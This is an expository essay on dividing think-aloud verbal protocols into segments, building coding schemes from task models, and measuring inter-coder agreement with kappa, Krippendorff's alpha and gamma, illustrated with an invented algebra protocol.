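# Segmenting and coding verbal protocols, and the reliability of the codes

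## What verbal protocols are and how they become evidence about a test

A verbal protocol is the transcript of what a person says while doing a task. Usually a researcher gives someone a problem, asks them to say whatever comes to mind as they work, records the session and transcribes it. The result is called a think-aloud protocol. Psychologists use these transcripts to learn how people solve problems. Engineers building expert systems have used them to identify knowledge that specialists cannot readily explain, and test developers use them to learn how test takers get from reading a question to marking an answer.

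A transcript alone shows little about how a person solved a problem. Researchers divide it into segments, the smallest stretches that get their own label, and give each segment a code from a list of steps the thinking might contain. A second coder independently codes some or all of the transcript, and the researchers check how well the two agree before drawing a conclusion about how the person solved the problem. The choices made at each stage can change that conclusion. Language models now produce something that looks similar, called a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. The trace may or may not be faithful to the process that produced the answer.

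The method grew out of introspection, in which trained observers reported on events in their own consciousness. Nobody else could inspect those events to settle a dispute about them, and in the 1930s behaviourists banned the study of inner processes. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) describes how researchers returned to studying these processes by treating the spoken words as the data. Anyone can read a transcript and challenge a researcher's interpretation of it.

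### The same answer by different routes

Test developers collect verbal protocols because a right answer does not show how the person reached it. Van Someren and colleagues print two protocols from psychology students working on the same puzzle, which asks for a son's age. The ages of the son and both parents add up to 80, the parents are the same age, and each is twice as old as the son. One student names the unknowns F, M and S, writes three equations, reduces them to 5S = 80 and gets 16. The other guesses that the parents are 30, which would make the son 20, and rejects this because a man of 30 cannot have a son of 20. This student then tries 35 and 17, 36 and 18, and 33 for each parent before finding that 32, 32 and 16 add up to 80. Both students would get full credit under a marking key. If the developer wanted the item to measure skill in setting up equations, the second student's credit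 is misleading.

Each question on a cognitive reflection test has a tempting wrong answer. The standard interpretation is that people who answer correctly stopped to reflect and people who give the tempting answer did not. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) had 201 people think aloud, in person or online, while taking a verbal version of the test. Most correct answers involved reflection and most tempting wrong answers did not, but there were exceptions in both groups. The standard interpretation therefore holds as a tendency but fails for some individual answers.

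Asking people afterwards how they did a task would be easier, but they remember their thinking as tidier than it was. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two ropes that hung too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter brushed against one rope so that it swung. This hint helped people discover sooner that they could tie a weight to a rope and swing it, but those who felt that the solution had come to them all at once did not mention the hint or denied using it. Thinking aloud removes the delay in which people reconstruct their thinking this way.

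### Response-process evidence in the testing *Standards*

American test developers take their vocabulary for validity evidence from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish jointly. In the opening chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, the word "validity" refers to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, never to a test itself. Several kinds of evidence can support an interpretation, including evidence based on response processes. This kind concerns the fit between the construct, meaning the characteristic the developer wants to measure, and what test takers actually do when they respond. In the chapter's example, the developer of a mathematical reasoning test has to find out whether people reason about the material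 or follow a standard algorithm that happens to work on those items. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, report that the category first appeared explicitly in the previous edition, published in 1999.

Under Standard 1.12, a developer whose interpretation of the scores depends on assumptions about test takers' mental operations should supply theoretical or empirical evidence for those assumptions. The chapter also limits this requirement, because sometimes several processes lead to a solution and the construct concerns only whether the person solved the problem. In that case, the student who guessed ages until they added up does not undermine the interpretation. So the need for protocols depends on what the developer claims, and a developer who claims only that high scorers get such problems right can do without them.

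The chapter lists several ways to gather the evidence, including questioning test takers about their strategies, keeping successive drafts of an essay, and recording eye movements or response times, but gives no procedure for any of them. For spoken reports, *Think-aloud Interviews and Cognitive Labs* (Leighton and Lehman, 2020), a training module for measurement specialists, distinguishes think-aloud interviews, which measure problem solving, from cognitive labs, which measure comprehension. The item below calls for a think-aloud interview.

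### An invented protocol

Suppose a test contains the item "3x + 5 = 20, choose x from 3, 4, 5, 6", and the developer wants it to show that students can solve a linear equation by undoing its operations. The following protocol is invented and is numbered roughly by clause, for reference only.

1. okay, three x plus five equals twenty
2. so I take the five over
3. that leaves three x equals fifteen
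4. so x is, um
5. well it has to be one of these
6. try four, that's twelve plus five
7. seventeen, no
8. five would be fifteen plus five
9. twenty, yes
10. so it's five

The solver begins with algebra, gets as far as 3x = 15, and then turns to the answer options without ever mentioning dividing by three. The answer is correct, but it is debatable whether the solver reached it in the intended way.

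### Which thoughts people voice

The silence in line 4 matters, and interpreting it requires a theory of which thoughts people say aloud. Most of this work relies on the theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). In this theory, people voice what they are attending to, meaning the few items in short-term memory at that moment, but not the processes that brought those items to mind. When they recognise a familiar pattern, retrieve a known fact or run through a well-practised routine, they can report only the result. An adult who adds 3 and 4 could report the two numbers, the plus sign and the 7, but not where the 7 came from, because memory supplied it directly. An adult who multiplies 17 by 45, however, attends to the partial product 315 on the way to 765 and can report it. Practice makes such intermediate steps automatic, so a novice may be able to report steps that an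 expert cannot. Even thoughts that do get attention may go unspoken, since people tend to fall silent when the work gets hard.

On this theory, line 4 has more than one possible explanation. The solver may have been unable to divide 15 by 3, or may have recalled 5 directly from memory and then checked it against the options. The protocol makes the first explanation more likely, because someone who already had 5 would have had little reason to try 4 first, but it does not rule out the second.

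Another worry is that talking changes the thinking. Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports into three levels. At Level 1, the person speaks thoughts that are already in words, and the theory predicts no effect. At Level 2, the person has to put images or other wordless content into words, which may slow the work but should not change its course. At Level 3, the person must select, explain or justify, which requires thoughts that would not otherwise have occurred. Most experiments in their review fit these predictions. In Karpf's experiment, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of figures apart solved as many problems as 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In Gagné and Smith's, people who had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, went on to solve a harder version in fewer moves. Other results fit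 less well. In Ericsson's own experiment with a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud made more moves on the first several problems than people who worked silently, but the two groups also entered their moves differently, so the cause remains unclear.

The literacy researcher Peter Smagorinsky argued that putting thought into speech always raises it to a new level of articulation. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, replied that the protocols he presented contained explanations addressed to a listener (Level 3), and that about 30 further studies had borne out their distinction. They also conceded that think-aloud protocols are often a fairly incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind a performance. This incompleteness is probably the bigger problem for a test developer, because careful instructions can keep the disturbance to people's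 thinking small but cannot make them report what never reached their attention.

### From recording to conclusion

In the procedure Van Someren and colleagues describe, the researcher divides the raw protocols into segments and then codes them. The researcher also analyses the task, builds a model of how people might solve it, and uses the model to derive the coding scheme and to predict what the coded protocols should look like. The researcher then draws a conclusion by comparing the coded protocols with the prediction.

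The wording of the instruction can distort a verbal protocol. "Please keep talking out loud while solving the problem" is about right, whereas "Tell me what you think" invites opinions. People need a few minutes of practice on a similar task, and after that the experimenter should say nothing except "Keep on talking" when they go quiet. Van Someren and colleagues note that people who normally solve problems by trying things at random may be embarrassed to do so in front of a researcher. Ericsson and Simon add that people who feel they must explain themselves drift towards orderly methods that are easier to communicate. Both effects can make a test item look better than it is, because a student who would have tried the answer options in an examination may use algebra when being recorded.

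Typing out a recording takes about ten times as long as the recording, and a typist can add an interpretation without noticing. Van Someren and colleagues warn against question marks in particular. In line 8 of the invented protocol, "five?" would suggest another guess, while "five." would suggest a result the solver had already worked out. They advise typing what is audible, marking the rest as unintelligible and, where possible, having someone other than the experimenter do the typing. The methods article *What Is Going Through Your Mind?* adds that the transcriber should ideally be a native speaker of the participant's language.

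The researcher then has to decide where one segment stops and the next begins. Lines 6 and 7 count as one failed trial if they are kept together, but as a calculation followed by a verdict if they are separated. The coding scheme can distort the evidence more than segmentation does. If it has codes for algebraic steps and for "checking the answer" but none for trying an option, coders will have to file lines 6 to 9 under checking, and the second half of the protocol will look like a student diligently verifying a result. Even careful coders could not then record that the student was trying options. Coders also have expectations, and one who knows that the final answer was right may interpret a vague line favorably. For this reason, the *Standards* treat judges as part of the evidence, so a developer who relies on judges should ask whether they are applying the intended criteria.

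Researchers check agreement between coders to guard against codes that depend on who assigned them. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* illustrates the usual practice. Participants thought aloud after each sentence of a text, and the researchers transcribed the recordings and divided them into idea units, each a complete thought. Four researchers coded the units for the type of reading process, such as paraphrase or inference. They coded 20% of the material in common, reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85, and resolved disagreements through discussion. That kappa is high by common conventions, but it is a good guide to the other 80% only if the coders were as careful when nobody else was coding the same material. Under Standard 1.9, a report should give the level of agreement and say whether the judges decided independently. The commentary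 adds that the report should make clear whether a percentage was calculated before or after a consensus discussion. This matters because agreement after discussion is almost guaranteed. Even perfect agreement does not show that the codes are right, since coders may share a faulty scheme.

The last step is to get from the codes to a claim about the test. Probably the most common mistake here is to assume that people didn't take a step because they didn't mention it, an inference that is invalid under the verbalization theory. The method is also so slow that researchers can usually apply it to only a small set of problems, so van Someren and colleagues recommend pairing it with quicker techniques to see how far the results generalise.

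### Testing a model or looking for knowledge

The chain as described belongs to protocol analysis, Ericsson and Simon's approach, in which the researcher states a model first and then checks whether the protocols fit it. Van Someren and colleagues give Ronald Hamel's study of architects as an example. Hamel proposed that designing is a cycle of analysing a problem, proposing a solution, implementing it and evaluating it. He derived codes from that model and found the cycles in the transcripts, although many architects believe that their ideas simply flow until a design emerges.

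Michelene Chi, a psychologist of learning, described a different approach, called verbal analysis, in *Quantifying Qualitative Analyses of Verbal Data* (1997). The researcher wants to find out what the speaker knows and how that knowledge is organised, and is less concerned with the order of the solution steps. The speaker is often explaining something. The researcher develops the codes partly by reading the transcripts, and typically counts statements of various kinds and compares groups of learners. This approach suits research on understanding, but it is less suited to claims about undisturbed test performance, because asking people to explain can change what they understand. When Chi and colleagues prompted students to explain a text to themselves, the students understood and remembered it better than a control group did.

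Protocol analysis of the invented protocol would begin with two predicted sequences. In the algebraic sequence, the student subtracts 5 to get 3x = 15, then divides by 3 to get 5. In the other, the student picks an option, multiplies it by 3, adds 5, compares the total with 20, and repeats if it does not match. The analyst would then check how much of each sequence appears in the protocol. Verbal analysis might focus instead on the second line, "I take the five over." This could come from a student who thinks of equations as objects that move across a sign, or from one who knows that it means subtracting 5 from both sides, and the analyst would look for other remarks that distinguish the two. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same student without either being wrong, because someone who understands equations well may still try the options when there are only four.

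## Dividing the transcript into segments and checking the divisions

Researchers must divide the invented protocol into segments before anyone can code it. Its ten numbered lines follow the clauses only roughly, so they do not determine where the segments should begin and end. A researcher who wants to see each step of the algebra needs smaller segments than one who only wants to know which of two methods the solver used. Each segment gets one code, so two steps in the same segment cannot appear separately in the results.

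### From the clause to the episode

Researchers who want small units usually use the clause, which has a subject and a predicate and so makes one claim about something. *Segmenting the Data*, a textbook chapter, recommends the clause for studies of what speakers claim about the world. It recommends the t-unit, a main clause and everything that depends on it, for studies of what speakers are doing with their words, such as proposing or evaluating. "I'll try four because it's in the middle" contains two clauses but only one t-unit, since the reason cannot stand alone. The guess and the reason therefore get separate codes when the unit is the clause, but share a single code when it is the t-unit.

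Sentences are more familiar but suit speech poorly. Speech has no punctuation, so the typist partly decides where the sentences in a transcript begin and end. Propositions avoid that problem. A proposition is a single statement that could be true or false, whatever its grammatical form. "The small blue block fell" is one clause but three propositions: the block is small, it is blue, and it fell. Two students who express the same content in different words should therefore get the same count, which helps a researcher compare how much they know. But someone has to break every phrase into propositions, which is slow and takes a lot of interpretation.

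The idea unit and all larger units are defined by meaning. A reasoning chain runs from premises to the conclusion the speaker draws from them, so it suits questions about how people infer or justify. An episode is a series of adjacent segments in which the speaker carries out one step of the researcher's model, such as testing one answer option.

A segment should be just large enough to contain one instance of whatever the researcher is studying. If it is too small, coders have to guess. Someone who sees only "seventeen, no" cannot tell what the solver rejected or why, and if the rest of the attempt is in its own segment, one attempt may count as two. If the segment is too large, it contains several things and no single code fits. *Segmenting the Data* describes a workaround in which coders apply a certain code whenever any instance of it appears in the segment, regardless of what else the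 segment contains. Researchers then find every instance of that one thing but undercount everything else. For example, if coders applied this rule to trying options, any algebra in the same segments would not be counted.

Michelene Chi's 1997 article on verbal analysis describes a study in which students explained a text about the circulation of blood. Chi wanted to count inferences, meaning statements that went beyond the text. One explanation counted as a single inference at a coarse grain and as three at a fine grain. In an invented example of the same kind, a student says, "the muscles are working harder, so they use up oxygen faster, so the blood has to bring more." A coder who treats the whole chain of reasoning as the unit records one inference, about why exercise increases the demand on the blood, while a coder who treats each proposition as a unit records three. Chi's two codings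 gave the same pattern of results, so there was little reason to make the extra decisions the fine coding required, and Chi kept the coarse one.

This is good evidence about that comparison but not about others. If everyone's explanations break into about the same number of claims, a finer grain multiplies all the counts by about the same factor and the pattern stays the same. If one group reasons in long chains and another makes isolated remarks, a finer grain will raise the first group's counts more. The easiest precaution is probably to repeat Chi's check on a sample of the transcripts.

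### Finding where a segment ends

Segmenters can divide a transcript by the form of the speech or by its meaning. Van Someren and colleagues recommend using form, by combining pauses with grammar, because speakers usually pause at phrase boundaries. Neither pauses nor grammar works well alone. People also pause when the task gets hard, sometimes in the middle of a clause, as in line 4 of the invented protocol ("so x is, um"). Cutting at every pause would therefore partly divide the transcript by difficulty.

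In conversations, researchers can also divide the transcript wherever the speaker changes. These turns are easy to identify, but one turn may contain several thoughts. When someone thinks aloud alone, the only speaker changes come when the experimenter says "Keep on talking", which can easily interrupt a thought.

Segmenting by pauses and grammar requires no knowledge of the task, and van Someren and colleagues therefore treat a segmented protocol as raw data. They report that people generally agree well when they segment a written protocol while listening to the recording, and less well when they have only the text. They give no figures, but the difference makes sense. A listener can hear whether "twenty, yes" ends one thought or leads straight into "so it's five", while a reader has only the typist's commas. It costs little to give segmenters the recording, and there seems to be no good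 reason not to. (No such remedy exists for a language model's reasoning trace, which nobody ever spoke.)

Other researchers divided transcripts by meaning rather than grammar. *Say you'll be there*, a study of how young adults respond to a friend's problems, divided conversations into "thought units", each a single thought by one speaker. It used intonation, pauses, interruptions and shifts of thought to find the boundaries, and deliberately ignored sentence structure. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, went further and let a coder mark any stretch of text to which a code seemed to apply. Their 101 interviews with people in policy research organisations averaged 90 minutes. Respondents digressed and backtracked, so a sentence or even a paragraph was often too short to contain what someone had to say on a theme.

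The invented protocol comes out differently under the two approaches. A simple grammatical rule, adapted from *Segmenting the Data*, is to start a new segment for each verb that has its own subject. The protocol has eight of these: "equals", "take", "leaves", "is", "has", the verb in "that's", "would be" and the verb in "it's". "Seventeen, no" and "twenty, yes" have no verb, so the rule does not say where they belong, and the segmenter has to attach them to something. The obvious choice is the calculation just before. A segmenter who goes by meaning might instead separate reading the problem, doing algebra, turning to the options, a failed attempt and a successful one. In line numbers, the results are:

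- By grammar: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10
- By meaning: 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10

The grammatical version gives "so x is, um" its own segment. A solver who was undoing the operations would have divided by three at this point, so a developer interested in that step will want it to stay visible. The version by meaning makes the same words the first half of a segment about turning to the options, where a coder may pass over them, but it makes the overall course of the solution easier to see. The two attempts make up two of the five segments in this version and two of the eight in the grammatical version, so a reader needs to know the unit to interpret a statement such as "a quarter of the protocol consisted of trying options."

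### Segmenting first and coding afterwards

*Segmenting the Data* argues for dividing the whole transcript into segments first and coding them in a separate pass, whereas many qualitative researchers select and code each passage in one step. A coder who does both at once has to decide where a topic begins and ends while also deciding what the topic is, and different coders will do this differently. Separate passes also make percentages easier to interpret. If one passage coded "algebra" is a few words long and another fills a page, the percentage of passages with that code is a poor measure of how much algebra people did.

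Another reason to set the boundaries before coding is to keep them independent of the coder's interpretation. A coder who believes that the solver was testing options can draw the boundaries so that each segment looks like a test. If the boundaries are already set, the coder may still choose the wrong label but cannot move the boundaries to fit it.

This separation is hard to keep when the units depend on meaning. Campbell and colleagues found that two coders would often apply the same code, but one would mark a single paragraph while the other also included the two or three before it as background. They could not tell whether such codings matched. To solve this, the lead researcher coded a transcript, then deleted the codes but left brackets around the coded passages for the assistant to code. Both people therefore coded the same text, but the brackets also showed the assistant which passages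 the lead researcher had thought deserved a code. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate agreement. They were not very worried, because their coders had mostly disagreed about how much text to mark rather than whether a code applied.

There is more reason to worry with a verbal protocol, because a bracket around "so x is, um" would alert the second coder to a difficulty they might otherwise have missed. The researcher needs to know whether an independent reader would notice it.

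Grouping segments into episodes also requires information beyond the transcript. Van Someren and colleagues give the example of a model with a step called "compute the average" and no further detail. A solver may add several numbers, count them and divide, in three separate segments. Only a coder who knows that the model treats these as one step will group them. Van Someren and colleagues therefore regard grouping as strictly part of coding, and advise doing it in a separate pass through the data. The five-part version of the invented protocol already includes some grouping. It combines lines 4 and 5 as "turning to the options", which makes sense only if the model includes giving up on one method and switching to another. If the model contained only an algebraic sequence and a trying-out sequence, line 4 would probably go with the algebra and line 5 with the trials.

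Coding by episode rather than by segment also changes the number of agreements. In Ronald Hamel's study of architects, one designer sketches a water tub and works out how it might drain, over five consecutive segments that all receive the same code. Van Someren and colleagues show that 13 segments, including these five, can equally be coded as three episodes. If two coders interpret the sketching in the same way, they have probably agreed on one judgement, but counting by segment gives five agreements.

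Sometimes a researcher can skip full segmentation and search for instances instead. A developer who only wants to know how many students tried the answer options can have coders read each transcript and mark only those attempts. This works well when the behaviour is easy to recognise and the question is whether or how often it happened. Campbell and colleagues similarly wanted to retrieve everything their respondents had said about a theme. Searching works badly when the claim concerns the order of steps or the share of the protocol that each kind of step takes up, because the unmarked text could contain anything. Most claims that students solved an item in the intended way involve order, so testing them requires coding the whole transcript. Searching also makes omissions harder to notice, because a coder can skim past an attempt without leaving any sign of it, whereas labelling every segment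 requires the coder to at least look at each one.

### Agreement on the boundaries

Many studies report how well coders agreed on the codes but not on the segments. In *Mapping the Distribution and Depth of Metacognitive Processes in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, two researchers independently coded a random 20% of the material. For the think-aloud data, they reached kappas of 0.87 for the type of process and 0.85 for the depth of the evidence. The article acknowledges that it has no separate reliability figure for the division into units and no count of the speech that the researchers excluded, and that the kappas therefore support only the consistency of the categories. If one person made all the divisions, the kappas could be high even if nobody else would have divided the transcript the same way.

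*Segmenting the Data* argues that segmentation by rule needs no such check, because any disagreement must come from fatigue or inattention and is easy to correct. That seems about right for edited prose, but it is too optimistic for think-aloud speech, as the two verbless lines in a ten-line protocol suggest. Researchers also have to find slips of attention before they can correct them.

The oldest measure comes from Harold Guetzkow, who proposed it in 1950. If one coder finds n₁ segments and another finds n₂, then

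U = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

U is a measure of disagreement, so 0 is the best score. Suppose coder A divides the invented protocol by meaning, as above, and coder B groups the lines in pairs:

- Coder A: 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10
- Coder B: 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10

A and B both have five segments, so U = 0/10 = 0, a perfect score, yet they share no boundaries. A's come after lines 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B's come after lines 2, 4, 6 and 8. The versions by grammar and by meaning get a worse score, U = (8 − 5)/(8 + 5) = 0.23, even though every boundary in the version by meaning also appears in the version by grammar. Krippendorff (2014) objects in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* that Guetzkow's coefficient does not specify what the coders counted. The coefficient is still a quick check for whether one coder habitually makes finer divisions than another, but it cannot show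 whether they divide the transcript in the same places.

A better check is to list every place where a boundary could fall and record whether each coder put one there. The ten lines have nine such places between them. A and B disagree at eight and agree only that there is no boundary after line 9, so their agreement is 1/9, or 11%. Kappa is −0.80, far below the zero expected by chance.

The result depends heavily on which places count as possible boundaries. The invented protocol contains 50 words. If a boundary could fall between any two of them, there are 49 places, and A and B agree about 41 of them, or 84%, even though they share no boundary. Nearly all of these 41 places are in the middle of a clause, where nobody would put a boundary. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is −0.09. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says which places were counted. *Say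 you'll be there* reports that two coders worked through 25% of the transcripts and reached 90.6% agreement on where thought units started and ended. That figure would be impressive if it covered only the boundaries that at least one coder had marked, but much less so if it also included every gap between words where neither coder saw a boundary.

The opposite problem appears in *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, a study of short written answers about dieting. Two student assistants first decided how many units each answer contained and then assigned the units to categories. Kappa was only 0.47 for the number of units but 0.88 for the categories, which the article attributes to segmentation being inherently a matter of interpretation. However, the assistants disagreed less often about the number of units (391 of 5,190 answers, or 7.5%) than about the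 category (721 of 5,697 units, or 12.7%). Answers averaged 1.1 units, so most must have contained just one, and two people would usually agree on the number by chance. The kappa of 0.47 implies chance agreement of about 86%. It shows that the assistants had trouble recognising the few answers that needed dividing, but not that dividing was harder than coding overall. Like Guetzkow's U, this kappa measures agreement only on the number of units, and two people can both find two units in an answer but split it in different places.

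One limitation of yes-or-no decisions is that a near miss counts as two errors. If one coder ends a segment after line 7 and the other after line 8, they disagree at both places, just as they would if the boundaries were twenty lines apart.

### Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing

Krippendorff deals with near misses by measuring how far segments overlap. "Unitizing" is his term for dividing a text, picking out the relevant stretches (the units) and labelling them, with gaps for everything irrelevant. The measure, like others he has proposed, has the form

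α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the coders and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the same units lay in random positions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives about 0.

Suppose two coders search the invented protocol for attempts to test an answer option. Both mark lines 6–7 as one attempt. For the second attempt, Coder A marks lines 8–9 and Coder B marks lines 8–10, because B considers "so it's five" part of it. The calculation below measures length in lines.

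1. Compare each unit with every unit of the other coder that it overlaps, and take the total length of the parts that do not overlap. This is 0 for the first attempt and 1 for the second. A unit that lies entirely in the other coder's gap would count as twice its own length, but there are none here.
2. Average these differences to get Dₒ = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.
3. Work out the difference that chance would produce for two units of lengths a and b. Slide one past the other a line at a time, through every position in which they overlap plus one in which they do not. The average difference is (a² + b²)/(a + b). For lengths 4 and 6, there are ten positions, the differences add up to 52, and the average is 5.2.
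4. Do this for every pair of units, including pairs from the same coder, adding up the numerators and the denominators separately. The lengths are 2, 2, 2 and 3, so there are three pairs of 2 and 2 and three pairs of 2 and 3. This gives Dₑ = (3 × 8 + 3 × 13)/(3 × 4 + 3 × 5) = 63/27 = 2.33.
5. Then α = 1 − 0.5/2.33 = 0.79.

Four units are far too few for a real reliability check, but they show how the measure behaves. If B had instead marked lines 6–9 as a single attempt, each of A's units would cover two of its four lines and leave out the other two, so Dₒ would be 2. Dₑ would be 48/16 = 3, and α would fall to 0.33.

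Krippendorff also offers coefficients that measure how much text the coders labelled alike, regardless of where units begin and end. A and B would score a perfect 1 on these in the second case because they marked the same four lines, even though A found two attempts and B found one. These coefficients therefore suit a researcher who wants to know how much of a protocol consists of students trying options, but not one who wants to count attempts. Both kinds of coefficient are called alpha, so researchers need to report which they used.

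In Krippendorff's worked example, two observers mark nine units between them and give each a value from 1 to 5. Of the five comparisons, two are exact matches and contribute nothing to the observed disagreement, two are partial overlaps that contribute 23 and 10, and one involves a unit that only one observer marked, which contributes 6. The observed disagreement Dₒ is therefore 39/5 = 7.8, and with an expected disagreement Dₑ of 15.24, α is 0.488. If the values are ignored and only the positions count, α rises to just 0.515. Nearly all the disagreement therefore comes from finding the units, and a better list of categories would hardly help. The coefficient based on the amount of text is 0.343 for the same data. Krippendorff remarks that data like these would not be acceptable by any standard.

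Anyone who computes these by hand should check which version of the formula they have. The original 1995 measure was so complicated that few people used it. Krippendorff published a simpler version in the first printing of the 2013 edition of his textbook *Content Analysis*, but withdrew it after Stéphane Bouvry, Yann Mathet and Antoine Widlöcher tested it on artificial data and found that it failed to detect differences it should have detected.

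### Gamma

The French researchers also developed their own measure, called gamma. Krippendorff's alpha compares every pair of overlapping units, whereas gamma first matches one coder's units to the other's and then calculates agreement from those matches.

Each possible pair has a penalty. For position, the penalty is the distance between the two starting points plus the distance between the two end points, divided by the combined length of the units, and then squared. In the first case above, lines 8–9 and lines 8–10 start together and end one line apart, so the penalty is (1/5)² = 0.04. If the units have labels, a difference in labels adds to the penalty, and the researcher decides how much weight to give it relative to a difference in position. A unit left without a partner normally has a penalty of 1.

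A computer then searches for the pairing with the lowest total penalty and divides that total by the average number of units per coder. In the first case this gives 0.04/2 = 0.02. In the second case, B marked one long attempt, so only one of A's two units can be paired with it, at a penalty of (2/6)² = 0.11. The other stays unpaired, at a penalty of 1. Dividing the total of 1.11 by an average of 1.5 units gives 0.74. The unpaired unit makes this a serious disagreement, even though both coders covered exactly the same lines.

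To correct for chance, the program randomizes the coders' work by cutting a coder's marked-up transcript at a random point and swapping the two parts. The units keep their lengths but now line up only by chance. The program does this many times, finds the best pairing of units each time and averages the disagreement that remains. Gamma is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by this average. The calculation is impractical by hand, but Mathet, Widlöcher and colleagues offer free software for gamma and for Krippendorff's alphas in *Inter Coder Agreement Measures*.

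Gamma is practical for protocol work because its pairing of segments is useful in itself. The researcher can see, for example, that A's seventh segment corresponds to B's sixth, that the coders gave it different codes, and that nothing in B's version corresponds to A's eighth. Gamma can also pair two short segments that are next to each other but don't overlap, which alpha would treat as unrelated. However, gamma depends on the penalties chosen for disagreements, so two studies can compare their gammas only if they used the same settings. When coders divide a whole transcript into clauses, the possible boundaries are obvious, and either measure adds little to a kappa calculated from yes-or-no decisions about those boundaries. Alpha and gamma are more useful when coders search for instances or mark units by meaning.

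### Coding agreement when the segments differ

Krippendorff's unitizing alpha measures coding reliability over protocols that coders have segmented differently. Van Someren and colleagues wrote in 1994, about a year before Krippendorff published its first version, that nobody can quantify reliability in such cases. They were right about kappa, which requires a list of items that both coders have labelled. No such list exists if coder A has two segments where coder B has one.

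In the earlier case from the invented protocol, A marks lines 6–7 and 8–9 while B marks 6–7 and 8–10. If both label the first unit "trial", but A labels the second "trial" and B labels it "checking", the overlap between their second units also counts as disagreement because the labels differ. The second comparison now contributes 1 for the extra line and 2 for the two lines with conflicting labels, so Dₒ = 3/2 = 1.5. Chance disagreement also goes up, because a × b is added to the numerator for each pair of units with different labels. Dₑ becomes (3 × 8 + 3 × 19)/27 = 3, and α = 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.50, compared with 0.79 without the labels. So the coders found roughly the same attempts but disagreed about what they were, and the researcher can see this without first making them agree on the boundaries.

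Linguists have applied the method to real speech. *Inter-annotator agreement in spoken language annotation* examines a Spanish scheme for colloquial conversation in which annotators divide speech into units and then label them. Most agreement studies give annotators the units ready-made, but this one measured agreement on both steps, using the alphas from *On the reliability of unitizing textual continua* (Krippendorff, Mathet, Bouvry and colleagues, 2016).

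Researchers still have good reason to give coders a shared segmentation before they start, as van Someren and colleagues advise. It lets the researcher use kappa, which more readers understand, and it separates disagreements about labels from disagreements about boundaries. But a kappa calculated this way doesn't measure agreement about the boundaries. To check that, before settling on the segments, the researcher can have two people independently divide a sample of the transcripts while listening to the recording, and report how often their boundaries match.

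## Building a coding scheme from a model of the task

After dividing a transcript into segments, researchers need a list of codes to label them with. In protocol analysis, they start from a cognitive model, which lists in order the mental steps someone could take to solve the task. They then write a code for each step that people are likely to express aloud.

### Task analysis

Van Someren and colleagues build the model in two stages. They begin with a task analysis to work out the possible ways of doing the task. They then adjust the result to fit what psychologists know about the people who will do it, such as how much they can hold in memory and what they have been taught.

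For word problems like the one about the son's age, their task analysis produces four methods. The students in that example used two of them, writing equations and correcting guesses. Someone who recognises a familiar situation, such as two amounts being combined, can apply the calculation that goes with it. A practised solver may choose the operation from the wording alone, adding whenever the question ends in "together". The psychological stage then narrows this list. For example, young children are very unlikely to write equations because they have not learned algebra.

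Researchers can base a task analysis on interviews, textbooks, published models of similar tasks, or their own attempts at the problem. Textbooks are a good source of concepts and procedures, but van Someren and colleagues find that textbooks leave out knowledge solvers need and the ways people really behave. An algebra textbook would explain how to undo the operations in 3x + 5 = 20, but it probably wouldn't mention trying each answer option in the equation.

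### The problem space of the Tower of Hanoi

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed a systematic way to lay out the steps of a task. In their theory, summarised by Anderson (1993), a state is a situation that can arise while solving the problem, and an operator is an action that changes one state into another. The states and operators together make up the problem space, and solving the problem means finding a path through it from the starting state to the goal.

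The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi. Disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, because each disk can be on any of the three pegs and the size rule fixes the order on each peg. The only operator is moving a disk. Most states allow three moves, but the states with all the disks on one peg allow two. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

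The problem space shows which moves are possible, but people with different strategies can make the same moves. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Simon published the protocol of a woman who worked on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi for about 90 minutes. VanLehn's *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies* (1989) reanalysed it line by line. After abandoning her first attempt, she solved the puzzle three times with the same 31 moves, yet her strategy changed. At one stage she reasoned back from a single disk: disk 3 had to go to peg C, so disk 2 had to go to peg B, so disk 1 had to go to C. By the end she was planning in whole stacks and talked about moving "the top two disks". A scheme with codes only for moves would code all three solutions identically. To detect the change in strategy, it also needs codes for goals, with separate codes for goals about a single disk and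 goals about a stack.

VanLehn also found that nearly all her extra talk came at every fourth move, starting with the first. Simple rules, such as never moving the same disk twice in a row, determine the moves in between, and on those she usually just announced what she was doing. She may have been applying these rules or running through a practised routine of three moves. VanLehn could not tell which, because both would produce the same moves and the subject said so little while making them.

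### Steps that solvers will not voice

Researchers therefore have to compare the model with the verbalization theory before writing any codes. If the scheme has a code for a step that nobody voices, coders will never use that code, and a reader may conclude that people skipped the step. Van Someren and colleagues suggest marking which steps will appear in the protocol and which may not. Someone solving a word problem may recognise that it involves a changing amount, but this thought passes quickly and has no everyday name, so they probably won't voice it. They are much more likely to mention the amounts themselves.

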